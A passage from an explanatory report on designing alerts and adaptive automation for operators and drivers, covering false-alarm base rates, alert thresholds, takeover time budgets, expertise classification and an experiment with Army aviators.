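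Making one cue stand out can also draw attention away from others. The FAA therefore recommended in 2003 that automated and non-automated cues be equally prominent, so users can check one against the other before acting. The 2021 draft chapter omits this recommendation, although the headset arrow that led students to the wrong object shows why it matters. A designer can make an alert salient enough to interrupt and still follow the recommendation by then giving the evidence for and against the alert equal space on the screen.

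The draft chapter leaves alerts to separate guidance, so it has no rule about using more than one sense. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) describes a driving experiment in which takeover requests worked best when they combined light, sound and vibration. In another experiment, the more senses a warning used, the more urgent, but also the more annoying, drivers found it. Designers therefore have reason to save the full combination for urgent alerts.

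Cardosi and colleagues recommend that systems behave as users expect from their training and experience, and that decision aids use terms suited to their users. But when users' expectations are wrong, as when a buyer takes the name "Autopilot" to mean that the car drives itself, the display has to correct them. The draft recommends telling users what information a decision aid uses, so that they don't assume it has information that it doesn't.

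The draft includes a recommendation to let users see the data behind any processed information, which is the closest it comes to a rule that designers must identify natural cues before removing them. Pandey tested one kind of replacement for such cues, a device that used vibrations to describe the road and traffic to people playing a game in a simulated self-driving car. They answered more questions about their surroundings correctly than people without the device, and looked up less often. Pandey argues that drivers are unlikely to mistake such vibrations for a takeover request if the request uses several senses. The experiment did not test whether the device improved takeovers, and looking up less could be dangerous if the device missed a hazard.

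Few experiments have tested these rules on both experts and novices, or on both younger and older adults. In the table, a dash marks a comparison that none of the experiments made.

| Rule | Experts and novices | Younger and older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Make critical cues stand out | Students before and after a meteorology lesson, but no experts | – |
| Use more than one sense | Sixteen pilots and 16 non-pilots supervising a drone | Several takeover experiments, one with 24 people in each age group |
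| Match the user's understanding | The same meteorology experiment | – |
| Keep or replace natural cues | The same drone experiment, which combined engine noise with a beep | – |

The rule about senses has the best support, though the drone experiment was too small to establish much. The other rules are reasonable for everyone, because nobody can use a cue without noticing and understanding it. There is much less evidence that different groups need different displays. The FAA's 2003 chapter requires tests with representative users in realistic conditions before a system enters service, but it doesn't require separate results for each experience level or age group.

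### Why most alerts can be false

An alert that catches nearly every failure can still be wrong most of the times it sounds, because failures are rare. Suppose a system checks itself at regular intervals and fails in one interval out of 1,000. Its alert detects 99% of failures and also sounds in 2% of the intervals in which nothing is wrong. In 100,000 intervals there are 100 failures, which produce 99 real alerts, and 99,900 normal intervals, which produce 1,998 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is

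$$\frac{99}{99 + 1998} \approx 4.7\%$$

or about one in 21. If each interval lasts a minute, the operator hears a false alarm roughly every 50 minutes and a real alert about every 17 hours.

More generally, if $p$ is the share of intervals with a failure, $h$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}$$

Raising detection from 99% to 100% would hardly change the result. To make half the alerts real, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

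In the 2021 draft, Cardosi and colleagues propose that a decision aid should offer a recommendation if it is at least 70% reliable. They cite research in which alerts that were 70% to 75% accurate were more useful than none, particularly when people were busy. Designers who apply this rule need to specify what the percentage measures. If it includes intervals in which an alert correctly stays silent, the invented alert is right in 98% of intervals, and an alert that never sounded would be right in 99.9%. Yet fewer than 5% of the invented alert's warnings are real.

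### Setting the threshold

Many alerts sound when a measurement, such as temperature, crosses a threshold. Suppose readings from healthy and failing machines both follow bell curves of the same width, and failing machines read higher on average. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the alert then misses failures that raise the reading only slightly. The table shows the results for the same 100,000 intervals when the designer changes only the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average healthy reading.

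| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 99 | 1 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 2.58 | 96 | 4 | 500 | 16% |
| 3.09 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |

Raising the threshold from lowest to highest avoids about 1,900 false alarms but misses nine more failures. If operators responded to every alert, this would be worthwhile only when a missed failure was less than about 210 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true of a delivery robot stuck in a corridor, but not of an aircraft about to hit a mountain. A high threshold can also delay a warning, because a developing fault takes longer to reach it.

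However, operators don't respond to every alert. According to the FAA's 2003 chapter, people tend to ignore, mistrust or switch off alarms that are seldom true. Suppose that operators respond to half the alerts at the lowest threshold, where one in 21 is real, and to 90% at the highest, where nearly half are. They would then act on about 50 of the 100 failures in the first case and 81 in the second, so the less sensitive alert would protect them better.

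Missed failures cause a different harm because people come to take silence to mean that all is well, as radiologists seem to have done when an AI left cancers unmarked. Cardosi and colleagues recommend that a system that has run for a long time without incident show that it is still monitoring. Operators can then see that the monitor is working, but not whether it can detect the particular fault they face.

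A designer can also use two thresholds, with a quiet notice at the lower one and a loud warning at the higher. In the example, 47% of the warnings would be real, but only about one in 200 of the notices that didn't escalate to a warning would be. Operators would soon learn to ignore the notices, much as Tesla drivers learned that the silent first stage of an alert was harmless. Notices may still be useful as background for someone already investigating a problem, but the designer shouldn't count on anyone responding to them.

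### How much time to give a driver

A takeover request also needs a threshold for how early it should come. Liang and colleagues found no agreement on the right time budget in the research they reviewed. Average takeover times differ widely between studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Researchers commonly use a budget of 7 seconds, but their recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds.

The studies disagree partly because they defined success differently. In one, older people said they preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another identified 10 seconds as a time budget that was both safe and efficient. Speed also matters, as one study found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

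Instead of a fixed number, Liang and colleagues propose a formula:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{takeover buffer}$$

The buffer has to cover the rest of the manoeuvre after the driver's first input, as well as any error in the prediction. Across the studies compared, the average buffer was 6.00 seconds and the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds, more than the usual 7. In one study that tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the chosen limit.

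A longer time budget is not always better. Drivers tend to take longer when they have more time, and may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results improve as the budget grows, peak and then slowly get worse. They recommend simulator experiments to measure the curve.

An invented example shows why an average takeover time is a poor basis for a budget. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. This reproduces the skew in real takeover times. One group has a median of 2.5 seconds and the other a median of 3.0, and the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithms) is 0.5 in both. The share of drivers who have not responded when a budget of $B$ seconds runs out is

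$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(B/m)}{0.5}\right)$$

where $m$ is the group's median and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With a 7-second budget, the value in brackets is 2.06 for the faster group and 1.69 for the slower one. The budget therefore fails about 2% of the faster drivers and 4.5% of the slower ones. A difference of half a second in the median more than doubles the failures.

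These drivers have not begun to steer or brake when they need to be in control. If drivers also need a 4-second buffer, 36% of the faster group and half of the slower group run short of time, because they take more than 3 seconds to respond.

### One budget, two budgets or a prediction

We can compare the three approaches using the same example without the buffer. Suppose the designer wants no more than 1% of drivers in either group to run out of time before their first input.

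| Design | Budget for the faster group | Budget for the slower group | Failures, faster group | Failures, slower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual budget | 7.0 s | 7.0 s | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| One robust budget | 9.6 s | 9.6 s | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| A budget for each group | 8.0 s | 9.6 s | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| A budget for each group, assigned the wrong way round | 9.6 s | 8.0 s | 0.4% | 2.5% |

Separate budgets save the faster drivers only 1.6 seconds, and putting a slower driver in the wrong group more than doubles that driver's risk. The single robust budget is therefore better here, if the car can provide it. At 70 mph, a car travels nearly 1,000 feet (300 metres) in 9.6 seconds, so it must detect the problem from that far away or slow down to gain time.

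If the groups are older and younger drivers, the example also shows why age is a poor proxy for how much time a driver needs. The slowest tenth of the faster group take more than 4.7 seconds, well above the slower group's median of 3.0. A car that set its time budget by age would give these slow younger drivers too little time and many quick older drivers more than they need.

Predicting each driver's takeover time could achieve more. Suppose a car can predict it well enough to halve the remaining spread, from 0.5 to 0.25. To keep failures at 1%, a driver with a predicted time of 2.5 seconds needs a budget of only 4.5 seconds and one with a predicted time of 6 seconds needs 10.7, so no single budget would suit both as well as separate ones.

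According to Liang and colleagues, the best-supported predictors are whether drivers are physically ready to take control and where they are looking. Signals such as heart rate depend less on the driver's movements but are also less reliable, and the researchers recommend treating them as optional. A car can measure readiness and gaze without knowing the driver's age. To limit the harm from wrong predictions, the car could use its predictions only to lengthen a standard time budget. A wrong prediction might then waste a few seconds or make a request seem premature, but it would not leave a driver with less than the standard time.

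### What to fix and what to let users choose

For most alerts, using one design that works for everyone means that the manufacturer has fewer versions to test and drivers can borrow a car without learning new signals. UN Regulation 171 also applies the same limits on inattention to all drivers. A single design works well when a feature that helps one group has little downside for the others. Vibration, for example, sped up responses in both older and younger people.

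One display for everyone works less well when people need different amounts of information, as novices and experienced operators seemed to in the robot health bar experiment. Cardosi and colleagues propose showing a short explanation first and giving more on request, so the system doesn't have to identify who is an expert. The FAA's 2003 chapter similarly suggests function-key shortcuts for experienced users, with the standard procedure still available to novices.

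Settings are most useful for things that people know about themselves, such as which language they read best or whether they can hear a high tone. They are less useful for choosing the display that will make someone most accurate, since people often choose badly. A short test when the user first sets up the system could work better than a menu. For example, a car could play tones at several pitches and volumes and set its alerts based on which ones the driver heard. Users should be able to change these settings, but not to make a critical alert so quiet that they would miss it.

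### Robots that adjust to their operators

Some systems try to estimate a person's skill from how they work, partly because novices and experts may need different messages. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which robots reported their confidence in completing a task to their operators, without taking the operators' expertise into account. Novices ignored the information, and performance suffered.

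*An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences* (Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar, 2013) describes a system that changed how much robots did by themselves according to the operator's skill. Jiang and colleagues explain that it measured how people drove the robots remotely, including how long they took to complete tasks and how often they gave commands. It then classified the operators by k-means clustering, which sorts people into a chosen number of groups by placing each person in the group whose average is closest to their own measurements. The robots gave more help where an operator was weak, which improved performance. Novices told the robots to stop more often than experts, who controlled them more decisively.

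Like the EXPERTise test, the method sorts people by clustering, which produces as many groups as the designer chooses, even if skill varies smoothly from person to person. An operator near the boundary between two groups could therefore receive much more help than another who is almost equally skilled.

The features can also mislead. An operator who gives few commands may be an expert who knows when to wait, or may not be watching. In the rail control task, students with higher cue utilization responded more slowly, so a system that judged them by speed would have classed them as less skilled. Jiang and colleagues raise a similar objection to a system that rated people by how few interactions they needed to teach a robot, and recommend also judging the quality of the finished task. Otherwise, people with low standards would stop correcting the robot early and appear skilled.

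### Noticing that a novice has improved

Jiang and colleagues also point out that the system built by Lewis and colleagues did not account for operators improving with practice. An operator it classed as a novice could keep getting a novice's help after no longer needing it. The help could also slow learning, because a robot that takes over the hard parts of a task gives the operator less practice at them.

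Milliken and Hollinger instead update the estimate of a user's expertise after each action. The more a user acts like an expert, the more likely the system is to class that user as one. An invented example shows how such an estimate could work and why it can still be slow. Suppose 60% of an expert's actions are of a certain kind, such as planning a route several steps ahead, compared with 30% of a novice's. Each such action doubles the odds that the user is an expert. Any other action multiplies the odds by $0.4/0.7$, or about 0.57. Starting from even odds, three expert-like actions in a row raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

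If a true novice performs 30 actions, 9 of them expert-like, the odds that this person is an expert fall to about 1 in 250. If the novice then suddenly becomes an expert, it takes about 29 further actions, on average, to bring the odds back to even. The longer someone has been a novice, the longer the system takes to detect the improvement. Designers can correct this by giving old actions less weight, but the estimate then fluctuates more, and one careless afternoon could cause the system to classify an expert as a novice.

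### An experiment with Army aviators

A display can also adapt to how busy a person is at the moment. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 US Army aviators, who had flown about 2,600 hours on average. On a simple simulator, the aviators had to respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and manage fuel, all at once. A computer model estimated their workload from the combination of tasks. The system could automate a task if the workload was too high, and hand one back if it was too low.

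Each aviator completed four sessions. In two, the display explained what the automation was doing and why, and in the other two it gave much less information. In one session of each kind, the aviators decided whether to accept a change, and in the other the system made the change itself.

The explanations increased workload (*p* = 0.002), although Vogl and colleagues had expected them to reduce it. The increase occurred mainly when aviators also had to decide on each change. The explanations also made aviators worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. Letting aviators control the changes improved their understanding (*p* < 0.001). The best combination overall was a display that let the aviator refuse changes and did not give constant explanations.

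These results conflict with part of the 2021 draft, in which Cardosi and colleagues recommend that users be able to understand what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Explanations on request, which both documents suggest, may reconcile the two. But an operator has to realise that something is wrong before asking for an explanation, so these explanations can't replace an alert.

Aviators who controlled the changes also spent less time looking at automated tasks. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-judged trust, but it could equally be complacency. The aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ detectably depending on who controlled the changes. The researchers could have tested the two interpretations by making the automation fail without warning and counting how many aviators noticed.

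The experiment shows how to design adaptive automation but not whether to use it, because none of the four sessions used a fixed system for comparison. The simulator also had advance information about upcoming tasks, whereas a real aircraft would have to infer workload from noisy signals such as heart rate and eye movements. The experiment included no novices, and too few aviators to compare them by age or flight experience.

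### Displays that change and the records they need

People may find an adaptive display confusing because they can no longer rely on what they have learned about it. An operator who knows where a warning appears will see it sooner than one who has to search. Cardosi and colleagues give conflicting advice on this in the 2021 draft. They recommend keeping important events in the same place on a display, but also rearranging information automatically as the state of the system changes.

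A designer can avoid much of the confusion by keeping the position and meaning of every alert fixed and adapting only its timing or amount of detail. Even a change of timing can mislead a driver, who may respond too slowly when the car allows 6 seconds to take over instead of the usual 10. A countdown would show the difference, but it could also draw the driver's eyes from the road. The FAA's 2003 chapter recommends against starting adaptive automation when the user doesn't expect it, but notes that the system may have to act first when workload rises suddenly.

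Adapting to a person also requires data about them, and a record of slowing reactions could interest an employer or an insurer. The privacy risk depends on what the system adapts to. A car that adjusts its time budget to where the driver is looking can delete the data within seconds, but one that tracks the driver's skill needs months of records, which could reveal an illness before the driver knows about it.

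Deleting the records can also make a crash harder to investigate. Liang and colleagues point out that every time budget is based on an assumption about what the driver can do, so a crash may be partly the fault of the system's design. They expect legal disputes to depend heavily on recorded data. If a car gave a driver 6 seconds because its software had classified that driver as quick, investigators would need to see the classification and the evidence for it. A manufacturer could protect most of the driver's history by keeping only the last few minutes of data before a takeover request, but those minutes would not show whether a classification based on months of driving was reasonable.
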